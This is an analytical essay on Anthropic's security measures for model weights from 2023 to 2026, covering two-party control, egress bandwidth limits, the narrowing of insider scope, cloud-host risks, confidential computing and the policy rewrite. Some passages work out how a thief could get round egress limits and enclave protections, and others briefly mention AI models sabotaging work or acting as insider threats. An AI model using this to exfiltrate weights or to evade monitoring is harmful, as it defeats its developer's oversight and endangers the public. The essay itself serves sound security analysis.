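Some readers thought the revision gave Anthropic too much room to judge its own work. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, said a policy "this dependent on figuring things out on the fly" was inadequate for risks that Anthropic's chief executive considered grave. The commenter worried mainly about the tests for dangerous abilities, which Anthropic's employees would now design as well as run.

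The same complaint applies to security. Two honest auditors checking whether a second person has to approve each request for the weights would usually agree, but they could easily disagree about whether a company is "highly protected" against "most" attackers. Anthropic also gave the final decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the senior employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They would inform the board and the Trust but did not need the board's approval, a requirement Anthropic had suggested in May. Outside experts might comment before the decision, but the policy did not require it.

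Anthropic argued that it could not predict which protections would work best. According to the list of changes in version 2.0, "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" requirements would let it adapt as it learned more. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) adds that a review of the first year showed the need for flexibility. For instance, the company had finished one set of tests three days late because it wanted to improve them. It also found that testing every three months had pushed its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

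Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, argued more broadly in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a company's commitment to the wrong measure may keep its safety staff from more useful work. He added that employees who think a rule is unreasonable may follow its letter and ignore its purpose. He wrote that binding commitments had turned out to be "harder to get right than I'd thought".

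These are good reasons to avoid very detailed promises, such as to use a particular brand of security key. They are less convincing as reasons to drop two-party control and SLSA. The examples in Anthropic's review were all about testing models. Anthropic did not identify any security measure in version 1.0 that had turned out to be a mistake, and it kept both practices in its plan on the day it removed them from the policy. It could have kept the requirement for a second person's approval and left the technical details open.

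The new standard did improve on the old one in some respects. Version 1.0 listed measures but included little about how to judge whether they worked. Version 2.0 named the groups that the defences should stop, such as organised criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, and called for independent tests by skilled attackers. A company can have every measure on a list and still be easy to steal from, for instance because it forgot to protect a backup. Under a standard that names the attackers, that gap counts as a failure, provided somebody outside the company tests the defences.

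### Activation with Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025, almost 22 months after the security post, Anthropic announced that it had activated the ASL-3 protections with the release of Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, 2025).

Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need the controls. The threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some tests related to such weapons, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

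Anthropic called the decision a precaution and said it might withdraw the protections if further tests showed that the model did not need them. But in its announcement, it also explained that its policy requires stronger protection unless it has shown that a model is far enough below the threshold. It could not show that for Opus 4, so if the protections had not been ready, it would have had to delay the model or break its own rules. Eight days earlier, in version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic had narrowed the group of insiders those protections had to stop.

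### Two-party control for the weights

Anthropic's 2025 report describes two-party control much as the post had. An employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The access then expires automatically. A footnote cites "Frontier Model Security" for more about the control, which makes two-party control the clearest direct link between the 2023 post and something Anthropic says it built.

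The control also makes monitoring easier. If nobody has permanent access to the weights, a security team can treat any visit without an approved request as suspicious. Otherwise, it might have to pick out one suspicious visit from the many ordinary ones made by hundreds of employees who can open the weights at any time.

The report omits much of what determines how well such a system works. Anthropic did not say how many people could request access, how many could approve it, or whether the person asking could choose the approver, so readers cannot tell whether its version is closer to the strong or the weak form of two-party control. Anthropic also did not report how often approvers refuse requests, which would help show whether they read them before agreeing.

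The system's start date is also unclear. Anthropic listed it among the improvements made for ASL-3 but elsewhere in the same report referred to its "continued use", so some form of it was evidently running before the activation.

### Reviewing changes to code

Anthropic also tightened the rules for changing code, but only where it stored model weights and security infrastructure. Some changes now needed extra reviews, and specific teams became responsible for the most critical parts.

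Engineers had to sign each commit (a saved set of code changes) with their own key, so an intruder could not add a change under an employee's name without also stealing that employee's key.

Anthropic used Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. For example, Claude checked small updates to changes that a reviewer had already approved. This can leave human reviewers more time for the code that protects the weights.

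But small updates to approved changes are an obvious place to hide an attack. An engineer could submit harmless code, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then add a few harmful lines as a minor correction. A model might miss those lines, and an attacker who knew a model was checking could write them to mislead it. Anthropic wrote that Claude would "augment" its reviews, which suggests people stayed involved, but it did not say whether a person had to approve every update. If not, no person other than the author would have reviewed the final version of some changes.

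### Building and running approved software

For SLSA, Anthropic reported a secure build pipeline with signature verification. It did not state which SLSA level the pipeline reached, so outsiders cannot tell how well it resists tampering.

The report also describes this pipeline only as a way to secure software. Anthropic did not report signing its checkpoints or keeping hashes of its training data, though it may do both privately. The published account covers the part of the 2023 proposal that software companies already practised, but not its extension to models. SSDF appears only in a list of frameworks whose standards the security programme "incorporates".

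Another new control allowed employees' computers to run only approved programs. This can block new harmful programs, which ordinary antivirus software can miss because it blocks only what it recognises as harmful. Anthropic said that this control, together with software that monitors devices for attacks, blocks "less sophisticated malware". It addresses the danger that Anthropic had ranked highest in 2024, an attacker in control of an employee's device.

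### Controls and staff in numbers

Anthropic said these measures were among more than 100 new controls. In the shorter announcement, it referred to "more than 100 different security controls" without calling them all new. The number is not very informative, because a company can count the locks on ten doors as one control or as ten, and a gap in one important control can matter more than dozens of minor controls.

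In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles, just inside the 5 to 10% that Anthropic had expected in its 2023 policy. A year earlier, the company had put the figure at about 8% and predicted that it would rise. Anthropic did not explain the drop. It may have counted differently, or its security team may have grown more slowly than the rest of the company.

The figure is also slightly above the 5% that RAND expects of a large company at SL3. But RAND counts only the security team, whereas Anthropic's figure includes "security-adjacent" roles. In a company of 1,000 people, 5.2% is 52 employees, so if three of them were in security-adjacent roles, the security team would be below RAND's 5%.

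### Limiting how fast data can leave

The most distinctive new protection was a limit on how fast data could leave the computing environments that hold the model weights. Anthropic called this "egress bandwidth control". It was not in the 2023 post or in either version of the policy. Anthropic described most of its other controls as established practice at security-conscious companies, but called this one "a more unique, experimental control".

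The idea takes advantage of the size of the weights. Suppose a model has 500 billion weights and each takes up two bytes. The whole file is then one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Dividing that by the speed of the connection gives the time a thief needs to copy it:

| Illustrative limit on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
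| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |

A thief could start after the office closed and finish before midnight at the highest speed, but the security team would have more than a week to notice at the lowest. If the team stopped the slower transfer after one day, the thief would have about 11% of the file, which would not be a working model.

The same limit can leave plenty of room for customers because a model's answers are tiny by comparison. Ten megabits per second is 1.25 million bytes per second. A 2,000-character answer takes up roughly 2,000 bytes, so the connection could carry about 600 such answers every second, ignoring the extra data that networks add.

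A speed limit applies no matter who is sending the data, so unlike two-party control, it doesn't depend on people judging requests correctly. It can slow down an attacker who has stolen two employees' accounts, or an employee who misuses access that a colleague had good reason to approve. Anthropic hopes the limit will eventually make theft very difficult even for an attacker who has broken through most of the company's other defences.

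A thief has several ways to save time, however. If ten servers each hold a copy and each has its own limit of 10 megabits per second, the thief can take a different part from each one and finish in 22 hours. The thief can also shrink the file to a quarter of its size by storing each weight less precisely, though this usually makes the model somewhat worse. Doing both would cut the time to less than six hours. The company therefore has to limit the total flow from all its servers, not just from each one.

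A speed limit on outgoing data also helps only if someone uses the extra time to detect and stop the theft. If nobody is watching, a patient thief who sends the weights slowly, mixed in with ordinary traffic, may succeed after several months. The limit doesn't stop someone who carries away a disk or who first moves the weights to a less protected system.

Anthropic sometimes has to move whole models, for example to a new data centre. It then needs an exception to the limit, which an attacker will look for. It listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as unfinished work but did not say which controls had them.

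In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" and did not publish them. It expected them to become low enough "over time" to make an undetected theft very difficult, which implies that they were not yet that low. To set the limits, the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which it said also improved its ability to spot attacks. It saw the limits as preparation for keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that became necessary.

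Some of RAND's experts had doubted that such a cap would stop thieves, and opinion inside Anthropic was also mixed. Karnofsky called the measure "a pretty good bet" but thought it was debatable. He credited the policy with speeding up the growth of the company's security work, but worried that it had put so much effort into a few measures, especially this one, that it neglected many small improvements that would protect more than the weights. The policy did not name egress controls at the time, so its flexible standard had not prevented the narrow focus he warned about.

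### What outsiders checked

Anthropic held four security certifications that involved outside audits. ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 are international standards for managing information security and AI systems, respectively. SOC 2 Type 2 is an auditor's report on whether a company's controls worked over a period of time, and CSA STAR Level 2 covers cloud security. The certifications are evidence that Anthropic ran an organised security programme, but weaker evidence about how well it protected model weights, because many companies without valuable models hold the same certifications.

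Outside specialists also audited the initial design of the ASL-3 controls, and Anthropic said they made important suggestions for improving it. A design audit can show that the planned controls would be adequate if built properly, but not that the finished approval system refuses a request with no second approver. Version 2.0 had called for plans that included checking a sample of the controls in operation. Anthropic's 2025 report gives no result from any such check on two-party control or the egress limits, and it does not name the auditors or publish their findings.

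Anthropic also paid outside experts to attack its systems and look for weaknesses, and said it would continue. These attacks could provide the best evidence, since they test the defences together rather than one at a time, but the company did not report how far the testers got.

The table compares Anthropic's 2023 proposals, its written commitments for ASL-3 models, and the practices it reported in May 2025.

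| Proposal in July 2023 | Written commitment for ASL-3 | Reported practice in May 2025 | Narrower than the proposal? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party control on all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models | Version 1.0: "multi-party controls", with no systems named. Version 2.0: not named | Second person approves access to weights; extra reviews for some code changes | Yes: weights and selected code only | Anthropic's word; outside audit of the initial ASL-3 design |
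| SSDF for model development | Version 1.0: adherence. Version 2.0: alignment "where appropriate" | Part of the security programme | Unclear: Anthropic does not list the SSDF practices it follows | Anthropic's word |
| SLSA for models, with a chain of custody | Version 1.0: SLSA and signature checks. Version 2.0: integrity checks, SLSA not named | Signature checks in the software build pipeline, at an unstated level | Yes, as reported: no signed record of a model's training | Anthropic's word |
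| Wider cybersecurity good practice | Version 1.0: a list of themes. Version 2.0: four criteria, with 5–10% of staff in security | More than 100 new controls; 5.2% of staff | No clear measure for comparison | Outside audits for four certifications; Anthropic's word for the totals |
| No proposal to limit outgoing data | Not named in either version | Preliminary egress limits | No: an addition to the proposals | Anthropic's word |

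## Which insiders and cloud hosts the controls cover

On 14 May 2025, eight days before announcing the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the group of employees those protections had to guard against. The change led to a dispute about Anthropic's staff and, six months later, another about the cloud companies whose computers run its models.

### The change of 14 May 2025

The ASL-3 Security Standard listed the attackers that Anthropic had to be "highly protected" against, including criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and its own employees. In version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic changed a footnote to that list but not the list itself. Because of the footnote, the standard does not cover every employee, although the list alone suggests that it does.

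The footnote distinguishes two kinds of insider by their access to "systems that process model weights". A basic insider "does not have persistent or time-limited access" to those systems, while a sophisticated insider "has persistent access or can request time-limited access". Anthropic promised "robust controls" against basic insiders. It put sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state out of scope, but said it would keep strengthening its protections against them in preparation for higher security levels.

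"Sophisticated" is an odd word for this group, because the definition depends on whether people can request access, regardless of their skill. A new researcher who can request access counts as sophisticated, while an expert hacker in another department who cannot request it counts as basic.

Before the change, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the new version "a minor revision" on its page of policy updates. The edit was short, but it widened the exclusion from a few people recruited by foreign governments to what could be much of the technical staff, whatever their motives.

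### What two-party control still does

In 2023, Anthropic recommended two-party control partly because large technology companies used it to "mitigate insider risk". The control applies to employees who "can request time-limited access". Anthropic introduced it just as its own standard stopped requiring protection from those employees.

The two decisions are compatible because two-party control also protects against outsiders. If a criminal group takes over the account of a researcher who can request access to the weights, the group is still in scope, and it cannot reach the weights until a second employee approves the request. Anthropic said in its May 2025 report that the control makes the theft of a single account less likely to expose the weights.

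The control still applies to the researcher herself, but Anthropic no longer has to show that it works against her. If she talks a careless colleague into approving a bad request and steals the weights, Anthropic will still have met the ASL-3 standard. It could also drop safeguards that matter only against employees like her, such as checks for colluding approvers, and still comply.

The exclusion may matter less than it seems to. A hacker who fully controls the researcher's laptop can do much of what she can, so defences that reliably stop the hacker will also hinder her. She still has some advantages over the hacker, because she can touch her physical security key when the system requires it, she knows how the company works, and her colleagues trust her.

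This reasoning assumes that a hacker using an employee's account counts as an outsider, which the policy does not state. That reading is more sensible because otherwise the promise to stop criminal groups would mean little. Anthropic's May report also lists coercing employees among the attacks it considered, but does not say whether that includes employees with access to the weights.

### Greenblatt's objections and Anthropic's reasons

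Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised the change the day after Anthropic announced the protections. He pointed out that outsiders could not tell how many employees it excluded, because Anthropic had not explained what it means for a system to "process" weights. He guessed that the term covers any way of working with the weights except through a tightly restricted interface. In that case, the change could exclude a large share of the staff.

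He also doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against organised criminals without being protected against its own employees, since hackers commonly gain access by breaking into an insider's account. According to the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. Reaching the model is different from copying its weights, so the incident does not show that the weight controls failed.

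Greenblatt also worried that excluding employees from the standard would weaken oversight from within. Employees who know about security can judge a company's defences by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves. If the standard doesn't cover theft by these employees, one who finds an easy way to steal the weights can no longer report it as a breach of the policy.

Anthropic's reasons concerned the two dangers that could make ASL-3 security necessary. One, which was behind the Opus 4 decision, was that a model might help amateurs make weapons such as biological ones. Anthropic thought this would require many people to have access to a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) than through theft. It added that the "relatively small number" of employees who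 might be able to steal a model did not change the risk much, but did not give the number.

The other danger was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company was mainly worried that such a model would sabotage work from inside the company, which it could do without being stolen.

Greenblatt answered both points. He argued that a thief might take a model for its commercial value, and that the copy could then spread to the amateurs Anthropic was worried about. A model that can replace junior researchers could also speed up AI development for whoever holds it, so it matters whether a careless or hostile group gets a copy.

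He added that ASL-3 security has to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold. For AI research, version 2.2 set that threshold at compressing two years of progress, at the average pace from 2018 to 2024, into one year. A model just below the threshold could be far more valuable to a thief than Opus 4, and Anthropic would still not have to protect it from employees with access.

Greenblatt had some sympathy for Anthropic's reasoning about weapons, thought most other companies had worse policies, and did not consider somewhat weaker security for Opus 4 a big deal in itself. His argument is stronger for research automation, which was not why Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025. That argument became more pressing in February 2026, while version 2.2 was still in force, when Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher but said this was becoming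 harder to rule out with confidence.

### Suspicion of a breach

The timing of the change also made Greenblatt suspect that Anthropic had broken its policy, which required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could not rule out the need for it. He reasoned that Anthropic would have had little reason to lower the standard a week before the launch if its defences had already met it. If Anthropic had reached its conclusion about Opus 4 before 14 May, it might have been out of compliance until the change took effect.

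Greenblatt inferred this from the dates and presented it as a concern rather than a finding. He suggested several innocent explanations, including that Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up, or that it might have reached its conclusion about Opus 4 only after changing the policy. He hoped the second explanation was wrong, because it would mean Anthropic reached that conclusion at most eight days before the release.

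The policy did allow Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer to approve a temporary substitute that gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. In its May report, Anthropic did not say when it had reached its conclusion about Opus 4 or whether its defences would have met the old wording.

The outside review that Anthropic had promised to commission roughly every year would not necessarily show whether an employee could have stolen the weights either. It was meant to check only whether Anthropic had followed the policy's main procedures, "not substantive outcomes".

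### Habryka's argument about cloud hosts

In 2023, Anthropic counted cloud hosting as an advantage because AI labs were already benefiting from some of the security standards that cloud providers followed. But a host's employees also have physical access to the machines. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter article by elsiejang1, reports that in November 2025 Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to have partnerships with all three of the largest providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The article also points out that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that runs them.

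Oliver Habryka, who heads the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that month that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy. In its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which all have their own AI businesses. Claude was available in so many of these companies' cloud regions that its weights were probably in many ordinary data centres. With a senior executive's support, an espionage team at one of the companies could get to the machines and falsify the access records. Habryka thought a competent team with unlimited physical access could then extract the weights without much difficulty.

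Habryka considered two exceptions in the policy that might have excused Anthropic. The policy excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the ability to develop new attacks using unknown software flaws. He argued that an espionage team already inside the data centre would not need such attacks. The policy also excluded sophisticated insiders, but he thought "insider" plainly meant someone who works for Anthropic.

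Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. He did not call Anthropic's use of their data centres reckless; his concern was whether the policy's promises meant anything.

His argument relies on public information about where customers can use Claude, since Anthropic's contracts with its hosts are private. Anthropic had said in May that its partners must have equivalent security controls, including code review by several people, protection against insider threats and approval before anybody accesses a deployed model. The hosts run these controls themselves, so the controls can stop a dishonest technician more easily than a scheme led by the executives in charge of them.

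### Clinton's and Karnofsky's replies

Jason Clinton, by then Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later wrote in a brief message that the May change dealt with the concern.

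Holden Karnofsky also wrote that the scenario was out of scope because of that change. He thought it natural to count people at a partner company as insiders and cited CISA's definition of insider threats. He argued that protecting against people with authorised access is difficult in similar ways wherever they work, and that Anthropic has its own reasons to keep that group small and vetted. He doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft unless AI were far more capable. For models at this level, he was mainly concerned about individuals and small groups of terrorists.

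Habryka replied that under this reading 2,000 to 3,000 people could count as sophisticated insiders, when he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and expected most people covered by the definition to work at Anthropic.

That exchange showed that Karnofsky's understanding of the policy differed from its wording. He had understood a sophisticated insider to be someone with authorised access to the weights, but the footnote refers to access to systems that process them. He said that even after asking around, he did not know why Anthropic had worded it that way. The difference matters in a data centre, where a technician may work on a machine every day without permission to see what is in its memory.

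Karnofsky then said he considered partner employees with physical access, but no authorised access to the weights, to be in scope. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he added that this was not his decision and he did not know all the details of how the company had checked its partners. Habryka thought such strong protection unlikely. By the end they mainly disagreed about whether someone with physical access to the hardware could extract the weights, and neither had public evidence to settle it.

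Another participant noted that Amazon had designed its Nitro System, which underlies its cloud servers, so that no Amazon employee can log in and read a customer's data, and that a security firm had reviewed the design and found no gaps. Habryka answered that physical access allows many attacks that do not require logging in. Both points can be true, and the review did not cover Google's or Microsoft's systems.

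Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. Until then, where the policy's text was "unintentionally ambiguous", Anthropic would follow the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer or chief executive. An outsider who read a promise differently had no one else to appeal to. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with a complete rewrite in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July.

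### Encrypting the weights so that the host cannot read them

Ordinary encryption protects a model's weights in storage, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and somebody who controls the machine may then be able to read them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) and Anthropic, describes how to use it for inference, or running a finished model.

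The method relies on an enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory even the machine's own operating system cannot read. It works as follows:

1. The AI company encrypts the weights and leaves the key with a key service, which releases it only under fixed rules.
2. The cloud host starts the enclave and copies the encrypted weights into it.
3. The hardware calculates hashes of the enclave's software and signs them, which proves what software is running.
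4. The key service compares the hashes with those of the approved software. If they match, it sends the key in a form that only this enclave can read.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights, runs the model and sends out only the answers.

If someone at the host replaces the program in the enclave with one that copies the weights, the hashes no longer match, so the key service does not release the key and the server cannot decrypt the weights. This is stricter than checking a model's signature before loading it, because a server that skips the signature check can still run the model.

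This is harder with AI models because they run on accelerators, specialised chips separate from the main processor. Some accelerators, such as NVIDIA's H100, can receive the weights in encrypted form and decrypt them internally. Others receive the weights unencrypted, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "not airtight". Pattern Labs and Anthropic also leave out the connections between accelerators, although a large model may run on several at once. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon and Google as well as NVIDIA, and Google's chips did not yet support confidential computing when elsiejang1 wrote about them.

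Physical attacks also remain possible. Someone with access to the machine might recover data from memory chips just after cutting the power, or infer secrets from side effects such as the time a calculation takes. This weakness matters most in Habryka's scenario, where the attackers run the building. RAND strongly recommends confidential computing with protection against physical attacks at SL4 and SL5. ASL-3 is meant to stop less capable attackers than those levels are, so a lack of confidential computing would not by itself show that Anthropic had failed to meet it.

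Much also depends on who controls the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run it:

| Location of the key service | Main advantage | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company's account with the same cloud host | Easiest to set up | The host, or anyone who can edit the access rules, could get the key |
| A machine the AI company owns | The host does not control the key | The company has to build and secure the service itself |
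| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves the enclave | Difficult to build, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage |

The easiest option again leaves the weights exposed to a single insider, or to an attacker who takes over one administrator's cloud account. Either could edit the access rules and then decrypt the weights without breaking into the enclave. A company can guard against this by requiring a second person to approve any change to the rules. This risk is a practical reason to apply two-party control to every system used to host a model, as Anthropic proposed in 2023.

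The enclave's software also needs protection, since whoever builds it could hide code that leaks the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the AI company and the host each build it from the same source code and compare the results. This check is realistic for an ordinary program, though it rarely works for training a large model. The company must also stop the key service from trusting old enclaves with known flaws, or an attacker could start one and use it to get the weights.

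Even a perfect system of this kind protects the weights only while the model is running. Unless training also happens in an enclave, an unencrypted copy exists before the company encrypts the weights for the host, and a careless backup of that copy can expose the weights. A thief could also keep a stolen encrypted copy and try to decrypt it years later.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic present a design but do not say whether Claude runs this way. Habryka took the design's publication as a sign that Anthropic's hosts did not yet meet its recommendations. That is plausible, though the three big cloud providers already offered confidential computing with some of the guarantees the design calls for. A later forum post, *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch systems based on the technique by mid-2027.

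## Security goals after the 2026 policy rewrite

Anthropic previously promised to keep the risk from its models acceptable regardless of what other companies did. It dropped that promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the strictest security measures are only recommendations.

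### The collective-action argument

Anthropic gives its reasons in the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on every company that builds frontier models. If one company paused to improve its defences while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

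| What AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more uses | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
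| Sabotage an organisation that relies on it heavily | Publish assessments of the risk | Limits on AI's access, code review and monitoring |
| Automate the work of large research teams | Research into extreme security; central records of AI development | Security roughly at SL4; controls on all insiders, including the chief executive |

The argument is strongest for SL4, the level meant to stop most operations by leading states, because a company that stopped training until it reached that level could fall far behind. The argument is weaker for two-party control, which Anthropic once said even young labs could manage. Anthropic could promise to keep requiring a second person's approval whatever its rivals did.

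A thief who wants the best model has to steal it from the company that has it, so weak security at other companies also does little to protect that company. Anthropic partly allows for this. If it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

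Anthropic made two more promises of this kind. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match those measures, delaying its own work if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to catch up but will not necessarily delay its work. Anthropic decides whether these conditions are met, and expects to often lack the information to be sure.

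### Where the 2023 proposals went

Version 3.4 of the policy does not mention two-party control, SSDF or SLSA. It still covers two-party control indirectly, because Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections and links to a May 2025 account of them that includes two-party control. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which are regular assessments of the dangers of its models, and promises to either keep the safeguards as described there or report noteworthy changes. Anthropic could drop two-party control without breaking its policy, but it would have to disclose the change.

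Anthropic's main security promise has also changed. From 2024 it had promised to be "highly protected" against most attackers. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals introduced with version 3.0, Anthropic promises to keep its protections as rigorous as they are now. It says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", though it hopes and expects to remain highly protected. This is realistic, since no company controls how skilled its attackers become, but a successful theft would no longer show that Anthropic had broken its promise.

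Some of the missing measures reappear in the recommendations for the industry. For example, RAND's SL4 includes SLSA Level 3. Anthropic also recommends that once AI can automate research, even malicious employees with the highest level of access should be unable to use a company's models to cause a catastrophe. In May 2025, it had excluded employees with access to the weights from the threats covered by its own standard.

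These insider controls should restrict everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". They are meant to stop insiders from stealing, misusing or secretly altering the company's models. Requiring a second approver would be a weak safeguard by itself, because employees may find it hard to refuse the CEO.

Anthropic adds that companies bound by a credible safety regime for the whole industry would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights. That would apply to Anthropic's cloud hosts, which are also its competitors, as Habryka described in 2025, but no such regime exists yet.

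### Objections to the rewrite

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic does not treat the Roadmap's goals as hard commitments, although it says missing them would "reflect poorly" on the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher, objecting in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself what counts as one. He accepted that nobody can know every red line in advance, but thought it was a bad sign that the company could not name any.

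Other critics felt that Anthropic had gone back on its word. One told Karnofsky that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the older policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Habryka had made a similar complaint in 2025.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had pushed for it for about a year. He said he wanted to remove old requirements that he thought had distorted the company's safety work, and that he was not responding to a sudden rise in risk or a recent loss of hope in regulation. He expected the Roadmap, the Risk Reports and more outside review to be better for safety. Whether public goals can replace binding rules depends on Anthropic meeting those goals even though it is free to change them. The first substantial results came in October.

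### The Roadmap's first results

In February Anthropic set a goal of starting one to three ambitious security research projects by 1 April. *Previous goals*, its archive of the Roadmap, lists the candidates. One was a trial of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk roles. Another would have tested doing all work with models, including research and training, through a software interface instead of with the raw weights. Both would have directly addressed the risk from insiders, but Anthropic chose two other projects.

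The first project was a small-scale simulation of how Anthropic would work under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical protection. Anthropic planned to list the necessary components and complete a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines by 15 May. On 5 May it moved the deadline to 30 September so that staff could work on broader security improvements. It also said that, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

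On 19 October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of this goal. It had made the inventory, started implementing the controls, and built prototype environments to test how much they would slow its work. It had not focused on the physical controls, and it published no figures for costs or timelines.

Anthropic did not say whether it had changed its view of isolated networks as a result of the project. It planned to move some systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon. That is probably easier than isolating its research, because research staff need many more tools and connections.

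The other project aimed to prove which model produced an answer. An attacker or a dishonest employee could replace a model's weights after training with a version that has a hidden flaw, and customers might not notice. Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether answers from its live systems come from a particular set of weights. It also began signing all the text that passes between its models and its internal systems, which revealed one harmless error.

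This is the closest Anthropic has publicly come to the chain of custody it proposed for models in 2023. It covers the end of the chain, where a model answers a request, and does not show what data or code went into the weights.

| Security goal | Target date | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start research projects | 1 April 2026 | Reported complete on 2 April |
| Isolated networks, first phase | 15 May, moved to 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved", mostly without the physical controls |
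| Prototype for checking which model gave an answer | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Central records of AI development, analysed by AI | 1 January 2027 | In progress |
| Broad hardening of internal systems | 1 July 2027 | In progress, with added goals for data centres and computing platforms |

Anthropic's January goal is to record all its critical AI development in one place and have AI search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". The searches could reveal misuse of access that a colleague had approved in good faith, though usually only afterwards.

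Anthropic's July goal is to complete "a strong majority" of the security improvements on its list. Its stated reason is that security depends on the weakest link, which is also a reason to worry about the improvements it does not complete.

The July date may also be too late. Anthropic recommends SL4 to the industry once AI systems can automate the work of large research teams, which it thinks its own systems could plausibly do as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the ones it lists do not include the broad hardening.

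### Who can reach the weights

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says that a second employee must approve requests for access to "model weights and other sensitive resources". In May 2025, the company had described this rule only for weights. Anthropic does not name the other resources, and it removed part of the description from the public version, citing public safety. It repeated the description in an April report on its Mythos Preview model and again removed some text, this time citing intellectual property.

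Anthropic published its next full Risk Report in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity commentary, two-party approval was still among the ten main controls on the weights. Anthropic had attached caveats to six of the ten controls but removed the caveats from the public version without indicating which six had them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the approval rule has exceptions.

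Karnofsky had said he would push for clearer wording about insiders. The February report instead keeps the 2025 definition almost unchanged and still leaves sophisticated insiders out of scope. In August, Anthropic said no frontier developer could yet protect its weights against such insiders, or against states using new kinds of attack.

Meanwhile, the weights have become more valuable. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an internal model that appears more powerful than its best released one. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought theft of this model would be "extremely bad" and criticised Anthropic for still protecting its weights only at ASL-3. Anthropic expects theft to become more tempting as it closes the easier ways to copy or misuse its models.

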